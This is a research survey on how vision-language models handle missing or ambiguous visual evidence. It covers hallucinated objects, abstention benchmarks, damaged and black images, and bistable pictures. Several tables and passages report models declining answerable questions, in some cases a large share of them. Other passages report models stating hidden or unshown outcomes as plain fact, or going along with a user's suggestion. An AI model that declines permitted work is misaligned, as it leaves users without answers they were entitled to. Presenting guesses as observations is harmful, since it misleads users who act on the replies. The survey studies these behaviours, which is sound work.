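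The models denied 44 to 62 per cent of the objects they had wrongly described. The probability of "yes" also distinguished real objects from invented ones well. Wang and Lai measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen real object gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen invented one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored 0.90 to 0.95 without any training for the task.

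AUROC depends only on the order of the probabilities, so a model can score high without sounding unsure about the objects it invents. To pick out the 35 per cent of mentions with the lowest probability of "yes", Wang and Lai needed a cut-off of 0.75 for LLaVA-1.5-7B but 0.9999 for Qwen3-VL-8B. Many of Qwen3-VL-8B's probabilities were so close to 1 that standard computer arithmetic rounded them to exactly 1, and telling them apart required extra precision. Part of the difference in probability between its real and invented objects was therefore between answers that any user would read as a plain yes.

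The models still said "yes" when asked about the other 38 to 56 per cent of their invented objects. The probabilities of "yes" for these objects overlapped with those for real objects, so no cut-off could separate the two groups. When Wang and Lai compared only objects with similar probabilities, the AUROC fell to between 0.50 and 0.77. So for a large share of the objects it invents, a model is about as definite when questioned as it was in the description.

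In an earlier study, *Self-Consistency as a Free Lunch*, Han, Hao and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of contradiction and checked by hand how reliable the answers were. They split descriptions into single facts and turned each fact into a yes-or-no question. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described a living room with a dining table and a potted plant on the floor. Neither was there, and the model answered "No" when asked about each.

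Han and colleagues checked 100 such answers per model. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the results were as follows.

| Type of fact | "No" answers that were right | "Yes" answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| An object is present | 94% | 97% |
| Relation between objects | 77% | 74% |
| Attribute, such as colour or number | 80% | 82% |

The answers were therefore less reliable about relations and attributes than about whether objects were present. Wang and Lai asked only whether objects were present, so their results may not apply to other details.

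The 97 per cent is largely compatible with models affirming around half of the objects they invent, because most objects in a description are real and "yes" is the right answer for them. On 500 COCO photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B described 1,232 real objects and 431 invented ones. If it affirmed all the real ones and 38 to 56 per cent of the invented ones, 84 to 88 per cent of its "yes" answers would be right. Chance could account for some of the remaining difference, since 100 answers spread over six cells leave only about 17 for each percentage in the table.

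These studies show that a model's description of an image is a poor record of what it will claim about that image, but not that the model admits doubt when asked directly. Suppose a model describes a dog beside a parked car and then answers "No" to "Is there a dog in this image?" The answer corrects the description but is just as definite. A model admitting doubt might say, "There is a dark shape beside the car, but I can't tell whether it's a dog", and neither study gave credit for such a reply. The contradiction is a useful warning, but only to someone who sees both statements.

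### Using the answers to correct the description

Wang and Lai built a system that questions the model while it is still writing. When an object looks doubtful, the system deletes the text back to that object, bans the object's name and lets the model continue. It also checks for synonyms and misspellings of the name, because models often reintroduced the object that way.

Because the two models have different scales, the system ranks each object against those in earlier descriptions and refuses a fixed share of the most doubtful. The ranking combines the probability of "yes" with the output of a small classifier that Wang and Lai trained on the model's hidden states, without human labels. The table shows their results for 500 COCO photographs.

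| Model | Share of mentions refused | Basis for refusing | Invented objects left | Real objects lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | – | 431 | 0 of 1,232 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20% | Question only | 210 | 76 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 20% | Question and classifier | 183 | 50 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50% | Question and classifier | 19 | 412 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | – | 440 | 0 of 1,212 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20% | Question only | 203 | 58 |
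| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20% | Question and classifier | 192 | 47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35% | Question and classifier | 137 | 189 |

The question alone removed about half of the invented objects, along with around one in twenty of the real ones. The figures for Qwen3-VL-8B understate the effect, because 127 of its original 440 "inventions" were scoring errors. For instance, the scoring program counted the colour orange as a fruit and "no dog" as a dog. At the strictest setting, 137 "inventions" remained, of which 123 were scoring errors.

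The corrected descriptions are more accurate, but they do not acknowledge more uncertainty. The system removes doubtful objects, so a reader cannot tell that the model considered them. At the strictest setting, LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions also lost a third of the real objects they had originally included. A system that wrote "possibly a dog" instead of deleting the dog could have kept many of these and shown the reader the doubt. It would have scored worse, though, because CHAIR, the measure that Wang and Lai used on COCO, counts a hedged object as a hallucination if it is not in the image.

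Han and colleagues instead used the contradictions for training. They had the model write several descriptions, ranked these by how many of their claims the model later denied, and trained it to prefer the more consistent ones. For LLaVA-1.5, the share of AMBER descriptions with a hallucination fell from 36.4 to 10.3 per cent. The method rewards a model for leaving out claims it would later deny, but has no specific reward for hedging them.

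### Descriptions of damaged images

A more direct test for doubt is to remove evidence from the image and see whether the description changes. In *Seeing without Looking*, seven open models described AMBER photographs before and after damage. One kind of damage blacked out half or three quarters of each photograph, and another mixed in random noise.

The models kept describing the images, with only modest changes. When three quarters of the photograph was black, the average share of unsupported objects among those mentioned rose from 6.9 to 10.3 per cent, and average coverage of the annotated content fell from 50 to 36 per cent. With the heavier noise, the unsupported share averaged 9.1 per cent and coverage averaged 46 per cent.

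Coverage can reward guessing here, because the annotations still describe the whole photograph. If a model sees sand in the visible quarter and correctly guesses that there is sea behind the black area, its coverage rises and the guess does not count as a hallucination. The scores also ignore hedges, so they show that the models kept naming objects when most of the image was blacked out, but not how confidently they named them.

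*Seeing without Looking* also tested a prompt that asked for a list of the most likely objects in the image. For 117 photographs, it measured how highly a chosen object's name ranked among all the tokens that could start the reply. The median rank was 85 when the object was visible and 458 after an image editor had replaced it. The paper takes the low rank of visible objects as a sign that the models represent them weakly. That conclusion seems too strong, because a list can start with a number or another object, and an object that ranks low as the first word may still appear later.

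The most revealing test replaced the photograph with a completely black image.

| Model | Unsupported object in description: original photograph | Unsupported object in description: black image | Coverage: black image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.8% | 95.5% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 35.6% | 78.8% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 26.9% | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 31.7% | 64.3% | 6.4% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 26.7% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
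| InternVL3-8B | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Molmo-7B | 47.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Qwen3-VL-8B invented whole scenes. Its descriptions of a black image matched 13.4 per cent of the content of photographs it had not been shown, presumably because it named things that many photographs contain. The scoring counts these chance matches as correct. Gemma-3-12B's result is harder to interpret because nearly all of its descriptions contained an unsupported object, yet none of its objects matched a photograph. The scoring program may have wrongly counted some stock phrase as an object.

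Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B had described many objects in the same black image, but direct questions again produced a different answer. Asked whether particular objects were present, the models answered "no" to essentially all of 300 questions. "No" is correct for a black image, but the prompt also allowed "unknown", and none of the models chose it.

The larger Qwen3-VL-32B rarely invented anything in its descriptions of the black image, and InternVL3-8B and Molmo-7B never did by this measure. These models may have acknowledged the missing evidence, but we can't tell from the scores, because "The image is completely black" and an empty reply would both score zero in both columns.

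## Do models admit that an image cannot answer a question?

When asked a plain question about an image, vision-language models rarely say that the image doesn't contain the answer. Most abstain far more often when told they may say "I don't know", and many can identify unanswerable questions when asked whether the image contains enough evidence. The improvement varies widely between models, and some smaller ones also start declining answerable questions.

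### Asking for an answer and asking about the evidence

He and Chen tested 11 models on the 300 test questions of VAD-R, half of which are unanswerable. They posed each question directly and also asked whether it could be answered. The questions cover the number of objects, the content of text or symbols, and the appearance or location of things.

| Model | Plain question: recall | Plain question: J | Answerability question: recall | Answerability question: false abstention | Answerability question: J |
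|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 0.13 | 68.0% | 18.7% | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.5% | 0.19 | 90.1% | 23.2% | 0.67 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23.3% | 0.23 | 96.7% | 14.0% | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 0.22 | 86.0% | 6.7% | 0.79 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.7% | 0.01 | 49.7% | 23.8% | 0.26 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.0% | 0.00 | 60.3% | 25.8% | 0.34 |
| InternVL3-8B | 8.6% | 0.09 | 81.5% | 25.2% | 0.56 |
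| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 4.6% | 0.05 | 91.4% | 45.0% | 0.46 |
| **Average of open models** | 11.4% | 0.114 | 78.0% | 22.8% | 0.552 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 0.20 | 96.7% | 23.2% | 0.74 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 0.11 | 98.7% | 61.6% | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.9% | 0.12 | 89.4% | 9.9% | 0.79 |
| **Average of closed models** | 16.3% | 0.143 | 94.9% | 31.6% | 0.633 |

With plain questions, the false abstention rate was 2.6 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, 3.3 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and zero for every other model. J therefore rose from 0.114 to 0.552 for the open models and from 0.143 to 0.633 for the closed ones.

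However, J can rise without the models getting better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones. Suppose a model rates from 0 to 10 how well an image supports an answer. When asked a plain question, it abstains only at a rating of 0, but when asked whether the question can be answered, it says "no" at any rating below 5. The ratings are equally good in both cases, but J is much higher in the second because the model also rejects questions with low ratings above 0.

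The open models' results fit this account fairly well. A standard model from signal detection theory assumes that the ratings of answerable and unanswerable questions follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Fitted to the open models' average answerability results, it predicts that at a recall of 11.4 per cent they would wrongly decline about 4 of the 1,200 answerable plain questions they received in total, and they declined none. The calculation is rough because it averages eight very different models, but it suggests that a greater readiness to say "no" could account for the whole gain in J. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 may really have been better at telling answerable from unanswerable questions when asked about the evidence. They wrongly declined four or five plain questions each, where the same calculation predicts less than one, but those counts are too small to be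 sure.

Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest recall of the 11 models on unanswerable questions, but it also rejected 61.6 per cent of the answerable ones, so its J was lower than that of the small Qwen2.5-VL-3B. Of the three closed models, GPT-5.4 mini abstained least under plain questions but had the highest J under answerability questions. A model's failure to mention missing evidence is therefore a poor guide to whether it could identify the problem if asked. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini are the small models of their families, so these results may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

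The results also depend heavily on what the question asks about. The next table averages them across all 11 models for each of the four kinds of question.

| Question about | Unanswerable questions | Plain question: recall | Answerability question: recall | Answerability question: false abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of objects | 63 | 5% | 78% | 22% |
| Text or symbols | 21 | 18% | 96% | 39% |
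| Attributes | 42 | 8% | 79% | 26% |
| Location | 24 | 39% | 91% | 15% |

When the models were asked plain questions, almost half of their correct abstentions were on location questions, which made up only 24 of the 150 unanswerable questions. The four Qwen models abstained on about two thirds or more of the location questions, while both LLaVA models and mPLUG-Owl2 abstained on none. He and Chen do not explain why abstentions were more common on location questions. Perhaps it is natural to answer a question about where something is by saying that it can't be seen, whereas any number looks like a proper reply to "How many?"

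The figures for text are relevant to the covered shop sign. When asked about the evidence, the models correctly answered "no" to nearly all the questions about unreadable text, but they also answered "no" to 39 per cent of those about readable text. With equal numbers of readable and unreadable signs, about 7 in 10 of their "no" replies would be right. A "no" is therefore a useful prompt to take another photograph, but weak evidence that the sign can't be read.

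### How far the VAD-R results carry

He and Chen's way of choosing questions probably makes the answerability results better than they would be on everyday photographs. One Qwen model wrote the candidate questions, and He and Chen removed those whose wording gave the answer away. Qwen3.6-27B then checked the remaining 4,066 supposedly unanswerable questions against the images, and He and Chen kept only the 926 that it confirmed with a score of at least 0.8 out of 1. A VLM had therefore already classified every unanswerable question in the benchmark as unanswerable.

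Qwen3.6-27B, which had checked the questions, also got the highest J in the test. During the check it saw a written explanation of what was missing, which it did not see during the test, so the result is not quite circular. But questions chosen by people might well have included more cases that VLMs fail to recognise. If anything, the selection makes the low recall under plain questions more striking, since the models answered these questions even though a VLM could confirm that they had no answer.

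Results on another benchmark, UNK-VQA, support this caution. Researchers made its questions unanswerable by editing either the image or the wording. He and Chen tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on it in two formats. The model was right 52.4 per cent of the time when asked to judge whether each question was answerable, compared with 74.7 per cent on VAD-R. It was right 18.7 per cent of the time when given three candidate answers and an "unanswerable" option, a form of permission to abstain.

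About 53.8 per cent of the UNK-VQA questions in this test are unanswerable, so a program that always replied "unanswerable" would have beaten the model in both formats. The multiple-choice score means that the model recognised at most 35 per cent of the unanswerable questions, even if it got every answerable one wrong. He and Chen marked a reply wrong if their program could not interpret it, so formatting may explain part of the failure. Asking a model whether a question is answerable evidently does not guarantee that it will judge the evidence well.

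The wording of He and Chen's answerability question may also have increased false abstention. It asks whether a viewer can "reliably" answer, and a model could reasonably say "no" when counting small, overlapping objects is possible but not reliable. Someone who needs to know whether a blurry label is safe to act on would want this strict reading, but a benchmark penalises it by scoring "no" as an error whenever an answer exists.

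### Training a model to abstain

The models could often recognise that an image lacked the answer when asked about it, so He and Chen tried to train them to act on that ability when asked a plain question. Their method, Rep2Act, has the model choose "answer" or "abstain" before it writes anything else, then explain its choice. It raised J from 0.13 to 0.73 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 0.19 to 0.77 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Scores on three ordinary tests of visual question answering changed by less than one percentage point.

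The results of simpler training on the same task depended heavily on the example replies. When He and Chen trained the 3B model on short answers and short refusals such as "I cannot answer", it abstained on only 28.0 per cent of unanswerable questions and answered 98.0 per cent of answerable ones. Adding written reasoning to the short replies raised the first figure to 73.3 per cent but lowered the second to 81.3 per cent. With detailed replies and no separate reasoning, the model abstained on 63.3 per cent of unanswerable questions and answered 92.0 per cent of answerable ones. J was about 0.55 for both of the last two versions, so they differed mainly in how often the model abstained.

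The gains mostly did not carry over to other benchmarks. The trained 3B model's J was only 0.12 on TUBench, up from 0.05, and 0.07 on UNK-VQA, up from 0.06, although He and Chen say that Rep2Act generalises effectively. These figures are for replies in which the model had to decide for itself whether to answer. It seems to have learned mostly to recognise the kind of missing evidence found in VAD-R, which is still useful to a developer whose users ask similar questions.

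Abstaining is also easier to teach than giving the right reason. He and Chen tested an existing method that predicts whether a question is answerable and, if not, starts the reply with "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because". With the 3B model, the method made the right choice between answering and abstaining 81.3 per cent of the time. But only 26.0 per cent of its replies gave the right answer or correctly named the missing evidence, compared with 30.0 per cent for the untrained model, which made that choice correctly much less often. After starting with the apology, the model has to give a reason, and it often invents one.

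### Permission to say "I don't know"

TRAPSBench, the set of simulated physics videos by Pramono and colleagues, tests permission to abstain. All of its questions are about content, so it never asks a model directly whether the evidence is sufficient. Each of its 1,404 pairs has an answerable version and an unanswerable version that differ in one respect. The two versions can differ in these ways:

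- In 202 pairs, the unanswerable video has an opaque wall in front of the outcome, such as a collision or the end of a ball's path.
- In 500 pairs, the unanswerable video stops before the outcome of a process that is too sensitive to predict, such as a tumbling die or a seesaw about to tip.
- In the other 702 pairs, the video stays the same and only the question is at fault.

Pramono and colleagues tested 16 models with three prompts: their standard robot prompt, the same prompt plus permission to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing, and the same prompt plus the JSON format. The table compares results for eight models under the first two prompts, averaged over the four datasets.

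| Model | Recall: standard | Recall: permission | False abstention: standard | False abstention: permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 1.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49% | 78% | 1.5% | 4.3% |
| GPT-5 High | 10% | 57% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 3% | 34% | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 38% | 66% | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 28% | 39% | 1.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 2.8% | 25.6% |
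| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35% | 46% | 9.6% | 12.7% |

Permission to decline raised J substantially for the larger models, from 0.29 to 0.79 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.09 to 0.56 for GPT-5 High, with almost no change in the share of answerable questions they got right. J rose only from 0.40 to 0.50 for Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, because its recall rose by 33 points but it also declined a quarter of the answerable questions. Qwen3-VL 8B's J barely changed, rising from 0.27 to 0.30.

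The instruction allows the model to abstain and also tells it not to guess, so some of the increase may come from the ban on guessing. A prompt that said only "You may reply 'I don't know'" could have a smaller effect.

The JSON version helps rule out reply format as the main cause. Averaged over the four datasets, it changed recall by at most 7 points for each of the 14 Gemini, Qwen and GPT-5 models, though the effect was larger on some datasets. The only exception among all 16 models was LLaVA-Video-7B, whose recall fell from 35 to 15 per cent. Permission raised recall by 11 to 56 points, depending on the model.

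TRAPSBench and VAD-R therefore test different things. Pramono and colleagues add one instruction and keep the question, the video and the free-text format the same, so that instruction almost certainly caused the increase. He and Chen's comparison shows how much more a model reveals when asked directly about the evidence, but part of the difference may come from the yes-or-no format.

The two benchmarks also can't be combined to rank permission against answerability questions. TRAPSBench has no answerability question, and VAD-R has no condition that adds only permission. Gemini 3.1 Pro's 83 per cent under permission and Gemini 3.8 Flash's 96.7 per cent under answerability questions come from different models, material and kinds of missing evidence.

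### Impossible questions and missing evidence

Under the standard prompt, models caught faulty questions more often than missing visual evidence, typically by about four to one according to Pramono and colleagues. They conclude that models are much worse at noticing missing information in an image than impossibilities in text. The results under the permission prompt complicate that conclusion. The next table shows average recall on the two datasets with missing evidence and the two with faulty questions.

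| Model | Missing evidence: standard | Missing evidence: permission | Faulty question: standard | Faulty question: permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 88% | 43% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43% | 78% | 55% | 77% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 12% | 68% | 25% | 61% |
| GPT-5 High | 4% | 59% | 16% | 56% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 28% | 6% | 40% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 6% | 9% | 50% | 69% |

With permission, the gap disappeared or reversed for the first four models. Those models could evidently detect that the evidence was missing in most of the videos, at least when the instruction raised the possibility, so their low recall under the standard prompt must have had another cause. One possible cause is that a model can still make a sensible guess about a hidden or unfinished event. For example, a robot controller that has to predict which way a seesaw will tip can pick a side and be right half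 the time, whereas a question about the weight of a colour has no right answer to guess.

Qwen3-VL 8B behaved differently. Permission to abstain made it do so more often on faulty questions, so it could follow the instruction, but its recall on missing evidence remained below 10 per cent. It failed either to recognise that evidence was missing or to connect this with the instruction. Adding "say if you can't tell" to a prompt may therefore work well with a large model but do almost nothing with a small one when evidence is missing, even if the small one rejects faulty questions.

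How often models abstained also depended on why the evidence was missing. When permitted to abstain, GPT-5 High did so on 74.4 per cent of the videos in which a wall hid the outcome and 43.3 per cent of those that stopped early. A visible wall may make the missing evidence easier to notice than an early ending does, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because Gemini 3.1 Pro abstained less often on the wall videos (84.3 per cent) than on those that stopped early (91.9 per cent).

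Exact figures for commercial models deserve some scepticism, because they changed between two evaluations that Pramono and colleagues ran with the standard prompt. On the videos with a wall, Gemini 2.5 Pro's recall rose from 13.0 per cent in the earlier evaluation to 35.8 per cent in the later one, while GPT-5 Pro's fell from 23.7 to 10.7 per cent. Providers can change the model behind a name without notice, and Pramono and colleagues can't rule out that this happened, though other details may also have differed. Repeated runs within the later evaluation usually agreed to within a few points. The four-to-one ratio comes from the earlier evaluation.

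When models failed to abstain, they seldom presented their answer as a prediction. Pramono and colleagues classified about 100 such failures from each of six models, and between 87 and 99 per cent of them described events that the video did not show. For a video of a seesaw, such an answer would be "It tips left" rather than "It will probably tip left". A user who reads "It tips left" has no reason to suspect that the video ended too soon to show this.

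Having the model reason before it replied had no consistent effect on abstention. Under the standard prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 49 per cent with reasoning and 34 per cent without it. The reasoning version of the large Qwen3-VL model had a lower recall than the ordinary version under that prompt (29 against 38 per cent), but a higher one with permission to abstain (74 against 66 per cent). GPT-5 abstained slightly more often with reasoning switched off than at its high setting, and with permission the difference grew to 66 against 57 per cent. A developer can't assume that a reasoning model will abstain more often when the image lacks the evidence, and results under one prompt may not hold under another.

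### An "unknown" option for damaged photographs

*Seeing without Looking* tests a narrower form of permission. Its questions are all about content. They ask whether an object is in a photograph, such as "Is there a baseball glove?", and the model must normally answer "yes" or "no". One experiment damages the photographs and adds "unknown" as a third option.

The yes-or-no version did not offer that option. It used photographs that contained the object in question, with a black box covering the object. The models had said "yes" to 93 to 99 per cent of the original photographs, and they still said "yes" to 44 to 84 per cent of the covered ones. Some of these answers may have been reasonable, since a player standing ready to catch a ball probably has a glove even if a box hides it. But the user can't tell from a bare "yes" whether the model saw the glove or inferred it.

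Such inferences can easily be wrong. When an image editor replaced the object with something unrelated, six models still said "yes" in between 27 per cent (Qwen3-VL-4B) and 63 per cent (LLaVA-1.5-7B) of cases.

The models could answer "unknown" instead of guessing, but most rarely did. The heaviest noise in this experiment mixed one part of the original photograph with three parts of random noise. The table also shows accuracy on the yes-or-no version under the same noise, which roughly indicates how often "unknown" would have been appropriate. About half of the questions have the answer "yes", so when noise hides the answer, a model should be right about half the time whether it guesses or always says "no". An accuracy of 75 per cent would then mean that the noise had hidden the answers to about half of the questions from that model.

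| Model | Yes-or-no accuracy: noise | Estimated share of questions the model could not see the answer to | Chose "unknown": noise | Chose "unknown": three quarters black | Chose "unknown": original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 60% | 80% | 81% | 5% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 54% | 92% | 78% | 9% | 3% |
| Molmo-7B | 75% | 50% | 16% | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65% | 70% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 71% | 58% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
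| Qwen3-VL-8B | 71% | 58% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 72% | 56% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

By this estimate, Qwen3-VL-32B chose "unknown" about as often as it should have under noise, and Gemma-3-12B came fairly close. The paper reports only overall rates, so it doesn't show whether they chose it for the right questions. Noise apparently removed the evidence the other models needed for at least half of the questions, but four of them almost never chose "unknown". Qwen3-VL-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B never chose it in any condition.

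*Seeing without Looking* concludes that current models have a limited ability to express uncertainty when evidence is insufficient. For noisy photographs, this fairly describes five of the seven models tested, but not the other two, which answered "unknown" for around four fifths of the noisy photographs and almost none of the original ones. These two are the largest models in the test, so size may play some part, but seven models from five families are too few to separate the effect of size from differences in training.

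The low rates for photographs that were three quarters black are harder to judge because the question is ambiguous. "Is there a dog in the image?" might mean "Can you see a dog in what I sent you?" or "Was there a dog in the scene?" If the visible quarter contains no dog, "no" is correct under the first reading and "unknown" under the second. Noise does not create this ambiguity, since a faint shape may be a dog under either reading.

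### When the image is missing altogether

In the extreme case, a model is asked about a photograph it never received, perhaps because an upload failed. *Seeing without Looking* approximates this by sending a completely black image, because some models require an image. Although "unknown" was an available answer, six of the seven models never chose it. The seventh, InternVL3-8B, chose it for 11 per cent of the questions.

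This includes Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemma-3-12B, which had used the "unknown" option for most of the noisy photographs. Their behaviour would make sense if they took the black rectangle to be the picture, since it contained no dog. Without the "unknown" option, six of the seven models were right 50 or 51 per cent of the time on the same kind of question, and Gemma-3-12B was right 57 per cent of the time. Always answering "no" would score about 50 per cent.

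But "No, there is no dog" would mislead a user whose upload failed, because it sounds as if the model has examined the photograph when it has received only a black image. A useful reply would be "The image is completely black. Could you send it again?", and an experiment that offers only "yes", "no" and "unknown" cannot show whether a model would write it. Tests with black images also cannot show what happens when the software sends the question with no image attached, because a black image still gives the model something to describe. Testing that case would require asking ordinary questions, such as "What name is on the sign?", with and without the photograph, and collecting free-text replies.

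## What do models do when more than one answer fits?

When a picture has two valid interpretations, or a question could refer to several things in it, vision-language models usually give only one answer. Some list the alternatives, but they seldom ask which one the user means. Training can change this, but part of what the trained models learned is one benchmark's rules about when to list and when to ask.

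The direct questions in this section are all about what the image shows, such as "Is this a duck or a rabbit?", not about how sure the model is. The model needs to say that more than one answer fits. "I can't tell" would often be the wrong reply, because nothing important in the images is hidden.

### One picture, two readings

A good short description of the duck-rabbit is "a drawing that looks like a duck or a rabbit, depending on how you see it". "A drawing of a duck" gives only one reading. "A line drawing of an animal" fits both readings, but the user wouldn't learn from it that there are two.

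*Evaluating Vision-Language Models on Bistable Images* (Panagopoulou, Melkin and Callison-Burch, 2024) had nine models describe 29 such images. Most descriptions mentioned at most one interpretation, and every model described the duck-rabbit as a duck. For a picture of a tree whose outline also forms a lion and a gorilla, however, the models nearly always named the tree and at least one of the animals. These results come from reading through the descriptions, so there are no exact rates.

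Panagopoulou and colleagues also measured which of two labels for an image each model gave a higher probability. Changing the brightness or colour had little effect on most models, but rewording a label could have a large effect. For a picture that can be seen as either a face or a beggar, replacing "beggar" with "panhandler" shifted the models sharply towards the face, probably because "panhandler" is a rarer word. A strong preference for one reading can therefore partly reflect how common the word for it is.

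The rates come from *Vision-Language Asymmetry in Bistable Image Captioning* (Agate, 2026), a later study of one open model, LLaVA-1.6-7B. The study combined the 29 images with 53 from a newer collection, AmbiBench, and one computer-drawn Necker cube, a wire-frame cube that a viewer can see from above or below. The model wrote 40 captions for each of the 83 images, 3,320 in all, in reply to "What is in this image?" and "Describe this image". A text model then recorded which reading each caption named.

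For ten images, at least 95 per cent of the captions named neither reading. Agate showed the model those ten again with a forced-choice question, such as "Is this a cube viewed from above or from below?"

| Pattern | Images | Open request | Forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default-dominant | 38 | One reading clearly leads | Not tested |
| Force-dominant | 7 | Almost always neither reading | One reading at least 70% of the time |
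| Force-balanced | 3 | Almost always neither reading | Each reading about half the time |
| None of these | 35 | Mixed | Not tested |

The three force-balanced images were all Necker cubes. Under the open request, LLaVA called one of them "a wireframe drawing of a cube" or something similar in all 40 captions. Agate counts such replies as abstentions, but they are omissions, because the model describes the cube rather than declining to answer.

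Under forced choice, the model gave a definite answer for all ten images, which is not surprising when the question offers only two answers. When the request changed, the model went from leaving out the ambiguity to stating one reading as fact, so neither kind of reply told the user that the picture has two readings. A user would notice the answer changing only if they asked about the cube more than once. Agate also doesn't report how often captions named both readings, which would be the best kind of description.

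### Where the second reading is lost

If a caption mentions only the duck, the vision encoder may have failed to represent the rabbit, or the language model may have received information about both animals and named only one. To find out which, Agate analysed the vision encoder layer whose output goes to LLaVA's language model.

The analysis used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large set, here 32 out of 65,536. Each feature tends to respond to one kind of content. Agate used pictures of only a duck or only a rabbit to find 15 features that responded to each animal, then did the same for five other kinds of bistable image.

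Both readings were active in 50 of the 69 bistable images tested. A reading counted as active if its 15 features responded more strongly than their median response to pictures that showed only the other reading. For example, the rabbit reading was active in a duck-rabbit if the rabbit features responded more than they did to a typical picture of a plain duck.

Up to half of the plain duck pictures would also pass this threshold for "rabbit", so a result of about 35 out of 69 would mean little. The evidence is strong for the duck-rabbits (12 of 12), the Necker cubes (13 of 14) and the pictures that show either a young or an old woman (7 of 8). It is weaker for hidden faces (10 of 15), and the results for face-vase pictures (7 of 16) and reversible staircases (1 of 4) are no better than chance. Agate left a comparison with randomly chosen features to later work.

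Agate then tried to change the captions by strengthening one reading's features inside the vision encoder, a technique called steering. LLaVA wrote one caption for each image at each of six strengths. The results were mixed:

- Steering the 12 duck-rabbits towards the rabbit produced two rabbit captions at the weakest setting and four at the strongest. Without steering, 11 of the 12 captions had named the duck.
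- Steering ten hidden-face pictures towards the face raised the number of face captions from three to six. Steering them towards the background produced at most five background captions, the same as without steering.
- Steering seven young-old pictures never produced a caption that called the woman young or old, although it did change details such as her hair.

Agate concludes that LLaVA settles on a reading in its language model, after the vision encoder has processed the image. For the ten images that got both kinds of request, this follows from LLaVA's architecture. The vision encoder never receives the user's text, so the language model gets the same visual information under both requests. The difference between avoiding a reading in one reply and choosing one in the other must therefore arise in the language model.

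The steering results are weaker evidence. The duck-rabbit effect is based on two to four captions. The failure with young-old pictures may only show that LLaVA doesn't usually mention age when it describes a drawing of a woman. Steering the model and then asking "Is she young or old?" would have been a better test. The paper also sometimes calls the young-old pictures force-balanced, but the answers for all four it names clearly favoured one option in its forced-choice test. It did not steer the Necker cubes, the only images whose answers were balanced.

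### Why models name one animal

*(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?* (Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues, 2026) studied duck-rabbits in more depth with five LLaVA models and four others. Models may have seen the famous drawing during training, so the researchers also generated 50 new pictures that look like a duck at one angle and a rabbit when rotated 90 degrees. For most of these, they found a tipping angle at which a given model was equally likely to start its answer with a bird or a rabbit. As controls, they made matching pictures with a duck beside a rabbit, and others with only one of the animals.

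Takatsuki and colleagues' main prompt was "List every animal in the image, each in one word", and they started the model's reply with "I see a". They searched for the most probable continuations and calculated how much of their combined probability came from those naming more than one animal. They also asked how many objects were in the image. The table gives the range across the five LLaVA models. In the picture "Raven-Bear", the dark area forms one animal and its background forms another.

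| Picture | Probability of answering "1" object | Share naming more than one animal |
|---|---|---|
| Classic duck-rabbit | 0.88–0.99 | 0–7% |
| New duck-rabbits at the tipping angle | 0.88–0.99 | 0–12% |
| Raven-Bear | 0.18–0.94 | 0–51% |
| Duck beside rabbit | 0.00–0.03 | 98–100% |

The duck-beside-rabbit controls show that the models could list two animals. But at the tipping angle they almost always named only one, even though the choice between a bird and a rabbit was nearly even. Someone who reads only "I see a duck" can't tell whether the model gave "rabbit" almost no chance or nearly half.

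When prompted with "Describe this image", models also generally named one animal more often than several, and adding "Think step by step" did not change this. Without that addition, Qwen2-VL-7B mostly named no animal. None of the models identified the classic drawing as an illusion.

Adding "There are two animals" to the prompt raised the share of replies naming more than one animal to between 37 and 56 per cent for the two LLaVA-1.5 models, but barely changed it for three of the non-LLaVA models. A higher share doesn't necessarily mean better replies, because the measure counts "a duck and a rabbit" the same as "a duck or a rabbit", although the first wrongly implies that the picture contains two animals. The increase may mostly reflect agreement with the user.

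The forced-choice question was "Is it a bird or a rabbit?" The models' answers changed as the picture rotated, and for some models they also depended on which animal the question named first. Takatsuki and colleagues did not use this question to measure whether models report only one reading, because its wording implies that only one is correct. The order effect is also a reason for caution about Agate's 70-to-30 splits, since some of the imbalance could come from the order of the options.

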